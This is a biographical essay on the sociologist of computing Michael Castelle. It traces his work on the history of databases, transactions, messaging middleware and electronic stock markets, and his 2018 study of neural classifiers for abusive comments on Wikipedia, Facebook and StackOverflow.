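# Michael Castelle: a professional biography of a sociologist of computing

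## Computer science, software work and graduate study at Chicago

Michael Castelle is a sociologist of computing and an Associate Professor at the University of Warwick's Centre for Interdisciplinary Methodologies, in England. He has written mainly on two subjects. His earlier work is a history of databases, the software in which large organizations keep their records, and of how related software helped turn stock exchanges into electronic markets. His later work concerns machine learning, in which programs derive their rules from examples instead of having a programmer write them. He pays most attention to neural networks, which consist of many simple calculating units joined by connections. A training procedure adjusts the strengths of these connections until the network's outputs are close to the desired ones.

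In *Michael Castelle*, his Warwick staff profile, Castelle describes research that draws on three fields: economic sociology, where he is interested in markets and platforms; the history of computing in the last decades of the twentieth century; and science and technology studies (STS), which examines how people make and use scientific knowledge and technology. He also takes much of his vocabulary from linguistic anthropology, which studies language as part of social and cultural life by observing how people use it.

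Some of this work is taught in neighboring disciplines. Miriam Posner assigns Castelle's 2013 article on databases and bureaucracy alongside a piece by Paul Dourish on newer kinds of database in Week 7 of a course reading list. Castelle's most visible publication on machine learning is probably *The Cultural Life of Machine Learning* (Roberge and Castelle, 2020), an edited book with nine chapters that approach the technology from the humanities and social sciences.

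### Programming before sociology

Castelle trained first as a computer scientist, earning a bachelor's degree in the subject at Brown University, where he was head teaching assistant for courses in operating systems and algorithmic animation. He gives no year for the degree. Operating systems courses teach, among other things, how a computer shares its memory and storage among programs that need them at the same time. A version of that problem is central to his later historical work. His teaching did not necessarily lead him to that work, but he began it already understanding the technology.

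Castelle then worked as a software developer and consultant. He lists work in open-source civic technology, online music sales, the visualization of neurological data, 3D animation software and massively multiplayer role-playing games. He gives no dates or employers for these jobs, so their order is unknown, and some may have overlapped with his graduate study.

The earliest dated record of Castelle at the University of Chicago is a medical conference abstract from November 2007, *Language-Related Cortex Can Be Identified Through Localized Task-Specific ECoG Gamma Activity* (Towle, Yoon and colleagues, 2007). He is third of its seven authors. The team studied twelve epilepsy patients, aged 12 to 44, in the days before surgeons removed part of the brain to stop their seizures. Surgeons need to know which areas handle speech, and they can find out by stimulating the brain's surface with electricity.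 The team wanted to map these areas without stimulation, using electrodes already on the surface of the patients' brains. The patients heard fifty words and repeated each one, then heard those words mixed with fifty new ones and repeated only the new ones. Over the main speech areas, and in some more distant places, electrical activity of 70 to 100 cycles per second changed with the task, and direct stimulation confirmed the locations.

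The abstract does not specify who did what, but it is a fair guess that Castelle worked on visualization, which appears in his own list of jobs. Towle and colleagues treat language as something to locate in brain tissue, an approach very different from the linguistic anthropology he later took up.

Castelle seems to have entered the social sciences through a single course. While working for the Department of Neurology, he audited "Introduction to Science Studies", taught by the sociologist James Evans and the historian Adrian Johns. In the acknowledgements to his dissertation, *Transaction and Message* (Castelle, 2017), he thanks Evans for his enthusiasm and support after he arrived in the social sciences. He does not say what year he took the course or why he decided to change fields.

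### The Chicago doctorate

Castelle wrote his doctorate in Chicago's Department of Sociology under Andrew Abbott, a sociologist who holds that social life consists more of processes than of fixed things. Johns and the sociologist Andreas Glaeser also joined the committee. Castelle also thanks Karin Knorr Cetina for her critiques. She had studied how currency traders deal with one another through screens, so she knew the financial side of his subject well.

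The money came from the university's Social Sciences Division, a graduate student fund at the University of Chicago Press, two British Studies Fellowships accompanying research visits to Britain, and the Arthur L. Norberg Travel Grant. The Norberg grant pays for work in the archives of the Charles Babbage Institute, a center for the history of computing at the University of Minnesota. The award seems to be small, since the institute's *Arthur L. Norberg Travel Fund* currently lists up to three $1,000 grants a year, with preference for graduate students and other junior scholars.

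The Charles Babbage Institute's *Past Travel Grant Recipients* lists Castelle under 2014, with the project title "Concurrency and Durability: Transaction Processing in the 1970s and 1980s". In databases, concurrency means that many operations go on at the same time, and durability means that a change survives a crash once the system has accepted it. So by 2014, a year after his article on databases and bureaucracy, Castelle had moved on from how organizations arrange their records to how a system keeps those records correct while many people are changing them.

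Castelle taught throughout his graduate study. He gave his own course, "Computing and Society", and a long-running introduction to programming in Python and R for graduate students. He also assisted on courses about science and society, content analysis, globalization and consumption. The department awarded him its Robert E. Park Lectureship, which let him try out his ideas on undergraduates he describes as "unsuspecting and talented". He does not say which course he taught under the lectureship, but it was probably "Computing and Society".

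### What would a sociology of databases look like?

The dissertation grew out of that question, which Castelle calls slightly odd. Two observations prompted the question. He had noticed that whenever a few people set out to do something together, such as making a short film or putting on a medium-sized social event, somebody sooner or later opened a spreadsheet, however disorganized the group was. The spreadsheets were often intricate, and members passed them around and updated them as the work went on.

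The other observation came from medium-sized online sellers, some of which had employed him for a while. They had grown out of mail-order firms in the 1990s. All of them ran on a relational database, which stores data in tables of rows and columns linked by shared values, and some also used older warehouse software on mainframe-style machines. As he remembers it, nobody at these firms had ever doubted that the company's operations belonged in tables, and few knew of alternatives.

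This is only one person's working experience, but it suggests that a sociologist could easily miss the shared table that everybody in a company consults and corrects all day. A chart of who reports to whom leaves the table out, yet the table may have more to do with how the work gets done. Castelle wanted an account of social structure "including spreadsheets", as he put it at the time. His search for one led him through the history of some deliberately dull-sounding software and on to the stock exchanges of New York and London, which he had not set out to study.

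### Four theoretical commitments

Castelle thought that existing social theory was poorly suited to the job, and he used the dissertation's first chapter to address this with four "philosophical interventions". He borrowed each of them from someone else, but combining them was his own idea.

#### Societies are technical from the start

Castelle begins with what some philosophers call originary technicity, the idea that every human society has had tools and techniques that people learn from one another. He draws mainly on the French philosophers Gilbert Simondon and Bernard Stiegler. He is fond of Stiegler, who once worked as a programmer-analyst at a French computing institute and whose remarks on technology, in Castelle's view, do not conflict with everyday technical practice.

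The claim is hard to deny when stated so generally. It becomes contentious when he lists the eminent theorists who, in his view, wrote as if it were false, including Talcott Parsons, Anthony Giddens, Pierre Bourdieu and Niklas Luhmann. He concedes that one can study much of social life without constantly thinking about tools, but he finds a theory of large organizations implausible if it leaves them out.

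Before there were electronic machines, a "computer" was a person who did calculations for a living, with pen and paper or a desk calculator. In 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing described an abstract machine that computer scientists still treat as the foundation of their subject. He modeled it on a person calculating, with a tape in place of the paper. Castelle emphasizes the paper. In his reading, Turing modeled a person plus writing materials, or "cyborg computation", rather than a mind alone.

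A principle that holds for every society cannot explain the differences between societies, or why one firm keeps its accounts in tables and another does not. Castelle seems to accept this. He treats the universal claim as a reason to investigate, and relies on the history of particular techniques to explain the differences.

#### "Technology" means several things at once

The philosopher Carl Mitcham distinguished four senses of the word "technology" in his 1994 book *Thinking Through Technology*. It can mean an object, a kind of knowledge, an activity, or volition, which is the purpose someone has in making or using the object. Castelle adopts the scheme and adds that the four occur together in any real case.

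In the earlier example of the human computer, the pen and the calculator are objects, knowing how to do long multiplication is knowledge, and doing sums to a set procedure in a room full of clerks is an activity. The purpose is harder to identify, because a clerk may know what the figures are for or may just be following the rules. If the clerk doesn't know, Castelle argues, we have to look for the purpose in the organization that pays the clerk. He finds the same idea in the German sociologist Max Weber. In 1910, Weber objected to a colleague's claim that all technology involves a person foreseeing the product, saying this was true of manufacturers who make calculations but not of factory hands working a machine they did not understand.

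Castelle uses the scheme mainly to criticize other scholars' work. He argues that scholars who focus on material things reduce technology to tools, while those who focus on social construction reduce it to practices. He complains that STS in particular has said little about specific computing technologies and what they do inside organizations, because it grew out of the study of science and prefers to study individual actors rather than firms. This is a sweeping charge against a large field, though he names exceptions, including the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's work of the 1990s. A defender of STS might reply that the quality of these exceptions weakens his criticism.

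#### Signs depend on their setting

The third commitment matters most for Castelle's later work. It starts from the American philosopher Charles S. Peirce, who held that a sign can relate to what it stands for, its object, in three ways. An icon resembles its object. A symbol stands for its object by convention, as most words do. An index has an actual connection to its object, as smoke has to fire. Linguistic anthropologists developed the idea of the index into indexicality, the way a sign gets its meaning from the situation in which it is used, as "here" and "you" do.

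Castelle gives the example of a weathervane. The wind turns it, so someone who knows about weathervanes can read the wind's direction from it, while someone who does not sees only a weathervane. Because people can interpret the same sign differently, he insists on asking who is reading it and in what circumstances.

Digital computers work on symbols, so before a program can do anything with an event, somebody has to write the event down in a form the program accepts. Castelle borrows the term entextualization for this step. It means turning speech or activity into a text or record that people can lift out of its original setting. Suppose a friend, asked about a party, says "I'll come if I can get away" in a tone that everyone present takes for a no. The organizer enters "maybe" in a spreadsheet, which is easy to count and to send to the caterer but doesn't record the tone. Castelle accuses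 people in computer science of often presuming that this step is harmless. He thinks it never quite is, since whoever reads the spreadsheet later has to supply a new context and may supply the wrong one.

Castelle says openly that he will not apply Peirce's scheme in detail. In the chapter he describes three kinds of sign and three kinds of interpretation, besides the three relations above, but he asks the reader only to remember that context and indexical signs go together. This requires much less of the reader, and it is the part of the theory that one can use on a database.

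#### Technical action unfolds in time

Castelle takes from Abbott, his advisor, the view that everything social is always "making, remaking, and unmaking itself". On this view, people have to keep producing stability. He gives the example of a late-twentieth-century server room, which looks uneventful because people lock the door, control the temperature, vacuum up the dust and make the backups. An organization can depend on its computers only as long as people keep doing this work.

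He then applies the idea to mathematics. Set theory, the usual foundation for modern mathematics, treats a collection as complete and given all at once, even when it is infinite. The Dutch mathematician L.E.J. Brouwer disagreed and saw an infinite sequence as a series of choices that someone keeps making and never finishes. Castelle sees a similar split in computing between data that are finite and fixed and data that keep arriving with no definite end. He calls the latter "codata", a word he traces to computer science of the 1980s. For example, the list of people who came to last week's party is data and fits in a table, while the messages guests send during the party are codata, because more can arrive until it ends.

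Castelle thinks so many people came to see data as a finished list largely because of how they were taught mathematics. Set theory shaped that teaching, he argues, and made static tables seem the natural form for information, even about things that were plainly changing. This is plausible, and the relational database does take its central notion from set theory. But he offers little evidence in the chapter about what programmers studied or how it affected the systems they built, and he leaves that case to his history of the databases themselves.

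## The history of databases, transactions and markets, 2013 to 2019

Castelle's question about a sociology of databases became a four-part history in which he asks, in turn, what data, transactions, messages and markets are. In *Transaction and Message*, he argues that stock exchanges could not have become electronic without two earlier developments in business computing: a dependable way for many people to change the same records at once, and a dependable way for programs to send each other messages. He also writes in the abstract that the changes in finance were "as political as they were technological".

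Castelle published parts of the chapter on data in the online journal *Computational Culture* in 2013. In 2016 he published parts of the chapter on markets in *Economy and Society*, and parts of the concluding chapter, on platforms such as Uber, in the European economic sociology newsletter. He developed the material on messages and markets during two research visits to Britain, where he worked alongside Yuval Millo, Emma Uprichard and others at the University of Leicester's business school and at the Warwick center that later employed him. Millo also co-wrote the *Economy and Society* article, with Beunza and Lubin, so the argument about markets is partly a joint one.

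### What is data?

The first databases were built for manufacturers that had too many parts to keep track of. IBM and an aerospace company built one to handle the hundreds of thousands of parts in the Apollo spacecraft. Charles Bachman built another for General Electric, and his design became the starting point for the network model. In a network database, a record contains pointers, which give the locations of related records. To find which parts a supplier ships, a programmer writes code that starts at the supplier's record and follows the pointers. Bachman approved of this way of working and called a 1973 lecture "The Programmer as Navigator".

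Edgar Codd, an IBM researcher who had studied mathematics, thought it was a waste of effort. In 1970 he had proposed the relational model, which stores everything in tables. One table might list suppliers, each with an identifier such as S1, and another might list parts, with identifiers such as P1. A third table pairs them, with a row containing S1, P1 and 300 if supplier S1 ships 300 of part P1. None of the tables specifies where anything is on the disk. The system answers a question by matching identifiers across the tables. If the company wants to add its warehouses, it needs two more tables, one for the warehouses and one for the parts they store. In a network database, it would need more chains of pointers running through the existing records.

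The two men argued about this in public. After Bachman spoke in Montreal in 1973, Codd hurried to the microphone to say that he disagreed entirely, and they debated again in Ann Arbor the next year. Codd wanted people who were not programmers to be able to query a database, and Castelle thinks Bachman's side had nothing comparable to offer them.

Castelle explains the success of tables partly through Peirce's theory of signs. A pointer is an index because the computer treats it as a direct reference to a place in memory. An identifier such as S1 is a symbol, and it connects to another record only when someone matches it with the same symbol in another table. Because the designers have not fixed the links between records in advance, later users can combine the records in ways nobody planned. This is a good account of what Codd's model made possible. Castelle also suggests that pointers imitate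 the physical relationship between a part and its supplier, which is harder to accept, since a pointer is connected only to a location on a disk.

He also gives a more practical reason. Offices had kept standardized records for decades, and Weber had put "the files" at the center of his theory of bureaucracy. Codd recommended treating everything "the flat-file way". His tables needed a fast method of lookup, and a structure called a B-tree provided it by narrowing a search in a few steps, much as a clerk goes from a row of cabinets to one cabinet and then to one folder. Castelle therefore considers Codd's proposal more conservative than radical, because it had computers do what offices already did.

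Even so, companies were slow to trust relational databases with their most important work. Don Haderle, who worked on them at IBM, recalled that the trade press did not declare them ready until 1988, when a new release of IBM's product could process transactions well enough to compete. That was eighteen years after Codd's paper, so the simplicity of tables cannot have been enough to sell the databases.

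### What is a transaction?

Suppose two programs withdraw money at the same moment from a bank account that holds 100, one taking 30 and the other 50. Both read the balance as 100. The first subtracts 30 and writes 70. The second then subtracts 50 from the 100 it read and writes 50. Both subtractions are correct, but the second write replaces the first, so the first update is lost and the account shows 50 instead of 20.

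The usual remedy is a lock. The first program locks the record, reads 100, writes 70 and releases the lock. The second program then reads 70 and writes 20. A large system cannot run every operation one at a time, so it lets operations overlap wherever the result will be the same as if they had run one after another. Computer scientists call this property serializability.

A transaction is the group of operations that the system protects in this way. In 1983 Theo Härder and Andreas Reuter summed up the requirements in the acronym ACID:

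- **Atomicity:** the whole group takes effect or none of it does, so a transfer cannot take money from one account without adding it to the other.
- **Consistency:** the data obey the rules of the application, such as that debits and credits must balance.
- **Isolation:** each transaction runs as if it were the only one.
- **Durability:** accepted changes survive a crash.

Castelle singles out consistency as different from the other properties of a database transaction, because a database cannot determine what counts as correct. Someone who understands the business has to specify it.

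Companies needed this kind of protection well before anyone had a theory of it. In the 1950s about 8 percent of American Airlines' reservation transactions contained errors, and booking a round trip between New York and Buffalo could take twelve people and up to three hours. The airline and IBM put a central system, SABRE, into operation in 1963. Historians often trace such systems to SAGE, the American military's air defense network, which also handled information in real time. Castelle thinks it is more important that two airline agents can sell the same seat, while SAGE's radar readings and weather reports do not interfere with each other.

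#### From Davies to Gray

In a 1972 report, Charles Davies of IBM assumed that some errors were unavoidable and asked how a system could recover from them. His answer was the "sphere of control", a boundary around a process within which the system could undo everything the process had done. His colleague Lawrence Bjork warned that designers could not add recovery afterwards. Few people grasped the importance of this work, since no existing system could do what the two men described.

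Jim Gray and others at IBM's San Jose laboratory made a simpler version work in the mid-1970s, while building a prototype of Codd's relational database. One problem was telling whether two locks conflicted. If one user asked to lock the records of all red-haired employees and another asked to lock those of all blue-eyed employees, the requests conflicted only if some employee had both. Gray's group gave up on such locks and settled for locking the whole database, an area, a file or a single record. In 1977 Gray wrote of large institutions that "when the system is down the corporation has amnesia".

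Databases and money are connected by more than the shared word "transaction". A warehouse database describes goods on a shelf and may not match them, but a bank makes a payment by changing its records. Castelle quotes a 1985 paper on Bank of America's systems in which Burman pointed out that, for a bank, the data are the inventory.

The legal scholar Ian Macneil complained in 1973 that lawyers treated contracts as discrete events, cut off from whatever relationship the parties had before and after. For Castelle, the ACID transaction is discrete in the same way. It suits a sale of shares between strangers very well but would be a strange way to represent a gift.

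#### Wall Street's paperwork crisis and the 1987 crash

In the late 1960s the New York Stock Exchange had trouble completing its trades. Brokers could agree on a sale in moments, but settling it meant moving a paper certificate through at least a dozen steps that each produced more paper. Brokerage firms hired about 25,000 back-office workers in 1967 alone, most of them inexperienced, and still fell behind. By August 1968 the exchange was closing every Wednesday so clerks could catch up. During this period and the downturn that followed, 115 firms left the exchange through mergers, resignations or liquidation.

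On October 19, 1987, when share prices crashed, the exchange handled 604 million shares, against about 19 million on the days that had overwhelmed it in 1968. It handled about 202,000 trades, two and a half times as many as on the Monday two weeks before. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator, found few delays in the exchange's information systems, though some regional exchanges and automated services had trouble. Much of the equipment came from Tandem Computers, which made machines designed to keep running when a part failed. Gray had worked there since 1980. In Castelle's view, by solving its old problem the exchange had made a new one possible, a crash in which the back office could keep up with the selling.

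He then qualifies this story by noting that an IBM system dating partly from the mid-1970s still executed the trades, while the Tandem computers collected and broadcast reports of prices and sales. The dates also fit poorly, because the industry set up its central depository for certificates in 1973, when the theory of transactions was barely public. Reliable transaction processing surely helped exchanges to grow, but the evidence from 1987 better supports a broader claim about dependable computing than one about Gray's formal concept.

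### What is a message?

Castelle then moves from the Tandem machines to messages. A transaction changes records in one central place, but traders elsewhere still need to know about it. A message informs them without changing the records.

In the 1980s many computer scientists wanted communication between machines to look like an ordinary step in a program. In a remote procedure call, one program calls another and waits for the answer before continuing. This is convenient when one program needs one reply, but it works poorly for stock prices, because hundreds of people want a new price as soon as it changes and nobody can predict when to ask for it.

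David Cheriton at Stanford explored an alternative that he and a colleague compared to publishing a newspaper. The sender numbers each message and sends it once to a group of subscribers. A subscriber who receives issue 7 right after issue 5 knows that issue 6 is missing and asks for it. Ken Birman's group at Cornell worked on the related problem of messages arriving in a different order at different computers. Their system made every computer process the messages in the same order.

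Financial firms paid to have these ideas turned into products. A bond dealer in the 1980s might have five monitors on one desk, each showing a different firm's prices, and miles of cable ran under trading-room floors. In 1985 Vivek Ranadivé raised $250,000 to start Teknekron Software Systems, which set out to connect these incompatible data sources. Merrill Lynch became a customer in 1988.

Teknekron called its product an "information bus", after the shared channel that connects the parts inside a computer. Every source of news publishes to the bus under a subject heading, and every program subscribes to the subjects it needs. A program that subscribes to "Eq.ibm.trade" receives a report of each trade in IBM shares, whichever source publishes it. The publisher does not need a list of subscribers, so a bank can add a new trading screen without changing the programs that supply the prices.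 Reuters bought the company in 1994 for $125 million, and it later took the name Tibco.

The industry came to call such products message-oriented middleware, meaning software that passes messages between other programs without making the sender wait. IBM released its own in 1993 and compared it to programs leaving each other voicemail. In 1998 a vice president at the New York exchange's computing subsidiary wrote that his organization sometimes thought of itself as mainly "a message switching company". His description strongly supports Castelle's view that historians of finance should pay attention to messages as well as transactions.

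### What is a market?

Castelle begins his answer with a distinction from the sociologist Patrik Aspers. In a fixed-role market, each party remains either a buyer or a seller, as when a steel company sells steel to a car maker. In a switch-role market, the same party can do both, as when a trader buys a share and sells it a moment later.

A stock exchange involves both switch-role and fixed-role markets. Traders in IBM shares switch between buying and selling, but the exchange is a business with a fixed role as the seller of a service. In the 1980s the New York and Philadelphia exchanges both offered trading in IBM shares and competed for brokers' orders. Castelle concludes that the exchange industry is "a fixed-role market that produces switch-role markets".

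Arguments about competition can confuse competition among traders with competition among exchanges. Traders compete over prices, and they usually get the best price where all the other traders are. Exchanges compete for traders, which spreads trading across several places. The finance scholar Larry Harris, whom Castelle quotes, warns that policies to improve one kind of competition typically harm the other.

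In 1975 Congress told the SEC to encourage a national market system, and in 1978 the exchanges introduced a network for sending orders to one another. The New York Stock Exchange became more dominant, although many people had expected it to lose business, because traders go where other traders already are. In 1981 the network carried only about 3 percent of New York's volume, and it could take more than 40 seconds to respond.

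The serious challenge came from Instinet, which had matched large investors' orders by computer since the early 1970s. It was legally a broker, not an exchange, so it avoided an exchange's duty to police its members. In congressional hearings in 1993, the head of the Pacific Stock Exchange called this an unfair burden on real exchanges. Instinet's president replied that regulating it as anything other than a broker would discourage innovation.

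A scandal ended the standoff. A 1994 study found that dealers on NASDAQ, an electronic price-quoting system, were avoiding certain prices, which suggested that they were colluding to keep the gap between buying and selling prices wide. In 1996 the SEC required dealers to display customers' orders that offered a better price than their own. The new rules also let electronic networks like Instinet post orders alongside the dealers and compete for the same customers on nearly equal terms. Two years later the SEC redefined an exchange as a body that brings together "orders", rather than "purchasers and sellers" as in the old law, and let the networks choose whether to register as exchanges or brokers.

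Castelle sees the 1998 redefinition as the law catching up with a change in technology, but his own account gives the law a larger role. Instinet had been using computers to match orders for two decades, yet in 1994 all such private systems together handled only 1.4 percent of the volume in New York-listed shares. They multiplied after the rules of 1996 made them a good business.

### Ride-hailing platforms as exchanges

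Uber and Lyft match people who want rides with people who offer them and take a percentage, rather than buying and reselling rides as a shop does with goods. Castelle therefore treats such a platform as a kind of exchange, a company whose product is a market. The comparison draws attention to how platforms compete for both riders and drivers, as well as to what happens between one rider and one driver.

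It also gives regulators a precedent, though not a comforting one. They can leave platforms alone and accept that one may become dominant, since riders and drivers attract each other just as traders do. Or they can do what the SEC did and make platforms show competitors their customers' bids and offers. A Lyft driver could then see and accept a request made through Uber. Castelle worries that platforms would compete ruthlessly for these requests, with none keeping even a temporary lead. He also asks what would stop a customer from building a matching system and becoming a competitor, as brokers did on Wall Street.

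The analogy is weaker for the thing being sold. IBM shares are interchangeable wherever the buyer is, but a ride starts at a particular place and time, and the passenger cannot resell it halfway. Few people switch between driving and riding the way share traders switch between buying and selling. A ride also puts two people in a car together, so a regulator has to consider safety and working conditions, and the rules on displaying share orders are no help with either. The comparison is most useful for questions about competition between platforms.

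### "Middleware's Message" and codata

After his dissertation, Castelle reworked its chapter on messages for the journal *Philosophy & Technology*. *Middleware's Message* (Castelle 2019) traces the lineage of messaging software from the stock ticker to the 1990s and beyond. Its unifying idea is codata, the open-ended kind of data that he had contrasted with the finished list in the dissertation's first chapter.

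His main example is the stock ticker, which reached the New York exchange in 1867. It printed each sale on a paper tape as the news came in, and nobody watching knew how many more sales there would be or when. Prices read this way are codata. If someone copies the tape into a table that evening, the same prices become ordinary data, because the distinction depends on how the information reaches the person or program using it.

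A program can wait for a whole list before it begins, but it has to process the items on a ticker as they arrive, because the ticker never ends. The Unix operating system, developed at Bell Labs, made this easy by letting users connect programs so that the output of one flowed into the next. One of its developers compared this to joining lengths of garden hose. Castelle suggests that social scientists have neglected codata because they nearly always analyze tables that someone has already completed and cleaned.

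Castelle also uses the ticker to take up an old argument about time. The French philosopher Henri Bergson held that we experience time as a continuous flow, which measurement falsifies by cutting it into pieces. Gaston Bachelard, who had worked for the French postal and telegraph service before he became a philosopher, replied that a feeling of continuity can come from separate instants. Castelle sides with Bachelard and uses the ticker as an example, since brokers watched a series of disconnected prices and felt they were following the market. He also draws on the American philosopher George Herbert Mead, for whom being social meant being several things at once. A single price on the tape could make one broker rich, ruin another, and leave most of the people reading it indifferent.

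In the 2019 article, Castelle finds the same pattern of subscribing and being notified in later systems, including Twitter and the Internet of Things, the network of everyday devices that report over the internet. A person who follows an account on Twitter, for example, receives its new posts without having to ask for each one. The resemblance does not show whether the people who built Twitter learned anything from Wall Street's software. Castelle's explanation in the dissertation is that engineers keep reinventing old ways of communicating whenever a new kind of network makes it possible.

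## Warwick and the move to machine learning, 2018 to 2021

By October 2018 Castelle had a post at Warwick's Centre for Interdisciplinary Methodologies, which he already knew from a research visit. The centre, founded in 2012, studies research methods themselves. According to the University of Warwick's *About* page, its staff come from the arts, humanities, social sciences and sciences, and teach postgraduate degrees in fields such as AI and society, visualization, and digital media. The centre suited Castelle, who had one degree in computer science and another in sociology.

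The dates of Castelle's career at Warwick are uncertain. The affiliation on a conference paper shows that he had arrived by October 2018, but he may have started earlier. The biographical note in Roberge and Castelle's book, published at the end of 2020, lists him as an Assistant Professor and a Turing Fellow. The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, awards the fellowship. When Warwick announced 37 Turing Fellows on September 30, 2021, Castelle was not among them, though his colleagues Emma Uprichard and Cagatay Turkay were. The centre's *Turing Fellows* page also lists only those two, so his fellowship had probably ended by then.

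His promotion to Associate Professor is harder to date. His staff profile gives both titles and still lists office hours for the spring of 2020. The promotion presumably came after the note in the book, so probably no earlier than 2020.

### Teaching

Castelle's main course in the new field was "Interdisciplinary Approaches to Machine Learning", a ten-week postgraduate module. The catalog entry for 2022/23, University of Warwick's *IM931-15 Interdisciplinary Approaches to Machine Learning*, lists lectures, labs and programming projects in R, a language popular with statisticians. The outline groups techniques by their input and output, so labeling photographs is "image to symbol" and machine translation is "sequence to sequence".

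Most weeks also pair a technique with an idea from social theory or the humanities. Students learn text classification alongside entextualization, the making of portable records, which Castelle had emphasized in his dissertation. They study image recognition with Peirce's idea of iconicity, or resemblance, and machine translation with poetics. In the week on reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, they also read theories of action.

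By 2026/27 the module had a new name, "Introduction to Contemporary AI: Techniques and Critiques", but the outline in the University of Warwick's *IM931-15 Introduction to Contemporary AI* is nearly the same. It still has no week on large language models, the networks behind today's chatbots. According to the entry, the actual sessions may differ from the outline, and they very likely do.

He also led "Big Data: Hype or Revolution?", a compulsory module for the centre's degree in big data. According to the 2021/22 entry (University of Warwick, *QS906-20 Big Data Research*), students consider whether very large datasets change how researchers choose samples, obtain consent and explain what they find. They write one long essay and do no programming. The outline contains little of Castelle's usual vocabulary, and he may have inherited it from a colleague, so the machine learning module is a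 better guide to his thinking.

### From markets to neural networks

Castelle's reasons for turning to machine learning are not on record, but his background had prepared him for it. He counts computational neuroscience, which uses mathematics and simulation to study nervous systems, as part of his academic background, presumably because of his early job in neurology. Nervous systems also inspired the inventors of neural networks.

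In September 2018 Castelle wrote two essays, "Deep Learning as an Epistemic Ensemble" and "Social Theory for Generative Networks (and Vice Versa)". Deep learning is machine learning with many-layered neural networks, and "epistemic" means concerned with knowledge. "Ensemble" may have a double meaning. In machine learning it is a group of models that jointly produce an answer, while Simondon, one of the philosophers behind Castelle's dissertation, used the word for machines working as parts of a larger organized whole. The "vice versa" in the second title means that Castelle expected neural networks to be of some use to social theorists, as well as the other way round.

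Castelle kept working on his older subject. A working paper on transactions in finance also dates from 2018, and his article on messaging software appeared the next year. His old ideas were useful in the new field because anyone who trains a program on people's comments depends on entextualization, just as anyone who fills a database does. This connection may also have drawn him to the field, but that is a guess.

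### Detecting abusive language

In October 2018, Castelle presented *The Linguistic Ideologies of Deep Abusive Language Classification* at a workshop on online abuse in Brussels. The paper examines what researchers assume about language when they train computers to detect abuse (Castelle, 2018). It opens with Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, who told the US Senate in April 2018 that hate speech was hard for AI because it was "very linguistically nuanced". Zuckerberg expected tools that could handle some of the nuances within five to ten years.

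Whether a sentence insults someone can depend on who says it, to whom, and what came before. Castelle therefore objects to the word "nuance", which makes abuse sound like a subtle property of the sentence itself that a good enough program could learn to recognize.

#### Beliefs about language

Linguistic anthropologists use the term language ideology for a set of beliefs about what language is and how it works. People often hold such beliefs without noticing. Castelle, who does not mean the term as an insult, finds several language ideologies in natural language processing, the branch of computing that deals with human language.

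One is the referentialist ideology, the belief that words have stable meanings and that people use them to convey information. Castelle sees it in static word embeddings, which represent each word by the same list of numbers in every sentence. Another is the performative ideology, which treats speaking as action. He quotes the anthropologist Jane Hill, who argued that referentialism makes people notice racist stereotypes and the performative view makes them notice slurs, but that they miss covert racist talk containing neither.

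He is also wary of the word "toxic", because it describes a matter between people as a kind of pollution that somebody has to clean up.

#### Three datasets and two networks

Castelle then trained classifiers of his own on comments from three sites:

- From Wikipedia, he used about 160,000 comments from the pages where editors discuss articles. Raters had sorted the bad ones into six kinds, such as threats and insults, which he merged into a single "offensive" category covering 10.2 percent of the comments.
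- From Facebook, he used about 15,600 posts and comments in English, many with some Hindi mixed in. Raters had judged 58 percent of those in the training data aggressive, openly or covertly.
- From StackOverflow, where programmers answer each other's questions, he used about 1.5 million comments. Users had flagged 3.8 percent of them as "rude or offensive".

The raters for Wikipedia and Facebook saw each comment by itself, while StackOverflow's users read the exchange as it happened. When a few of them flagged a comment as offensive, the site removed it. Castelle therefore treats flagging as an example of metapragmatics, the ways in which speakers signal or comment on what an utterance is doing in its context.

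He tried two kinds of neural network on each dataset. A convolutional network looks for patterns in short runs of words, so it is good at catching swear words and slurs. A recurrent network processes a comment word by word and keeps a running memory of the words it has already processed. His version did this in both directions.

In the results below, precision is the share of comments a network classified as offensive that were labeled offensive. Recall is the share of comments labeled offensive that the network classified as offensive.

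| Dataset | Network | Precision (offensive) | Recall (offensive) | Overall F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | Convolutional | 0.74 | 0.76 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia | Recurrent | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Facebook | Convolutional | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
| Facebook | Recurrent | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| StackOverflow | Convolutional | 0.56 | 0.19 | 0.68 |
| StackOverflow | Recurrent | 0.59 | 0.22 | 0.69 |

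F1 combines precision and recall in one number. Castelle labels the overall scores "micro-averaged", apparently by mistake. A micro-average over offensive and ordinary comments would be about 0.96 for StackOverflow, where a program that never flagged anything would be right 96 percent of the time. His figures are close to an average that gives the two classes equal weight. The important result is in the recall column. The networks found about three quarters or more of the offensive comments on Wikipedia and Facebook, but only about a fifth on StackOverflow.

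#### What the networks missed

Castelle went through the networks' mistakes on StackOverflow comments. Both networks had marked 23 unflagged comments as offensive, and he thought all but two at least arguably deserved the flag, for example "teach him instead of being a dick." The networks were mostly right about these comments, which users had not bothered to flag.

Both networks missed about three quarters of the 355 comments that users had flagged as offensive. Castelle gave 100 of the missed comments to three human raters, and a majority of the raters found only 11 of them offensive. The others included "please post *code,* not screenshots" and a correction of someone's grammar. A newcomer who had just asked for help might find either one rude, but that is hard to tell from the words alone.

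Most of the missed Wikipedia comments had unconventional spellings. Other researchers were already addressing this problem with programs that read individual characters instead of whole words.

Castelle concludes that the networks work well when the offense is in the words and badly when it depends on the context. He attributes the failures to the task rather than to neural networks as such, because researchers remove a comment from its conversation and then expect a program to determine what it meant. He therefore suggests that their tools "may, in part, be material embodiments" of language ideologies.

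Castelle's best evidence comes from the human raters. If people cannot find the insult in a comment either, a better network reading the same words is unlikely to find it. But the experiment does not show that context would have solved the problem, because some of the flags may have been mistakes or spite. Someone flagged a comment that said its reader deserved "an unlimited amount of upvotes", for example. The comment may have been sarcastic, or the flag may have been an accident. Castelle could have shown the raters whole threads to see whether they changed their minds, though the site's deletions would have made that difficult.

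The comparison between sites is also loose, because StackOverflow and Wikipedia differ in subject and etiquette as well as in who labeled the comments. Castelle rules out the rarity of offensive comments as an explanation because they are rare in both datasets, but they are almost three times as rare on StackOverflow.

The claim about ideology is an interpretation, and no accuracy score could prove it. It is still useful because it identifies a choice that researchers had made about their data and could make differently. Its complaint about fixed meanings does not apply to newer language models, which represent the same word differently in different sentences. These models still cannot use a conversation unless someone supplies it.

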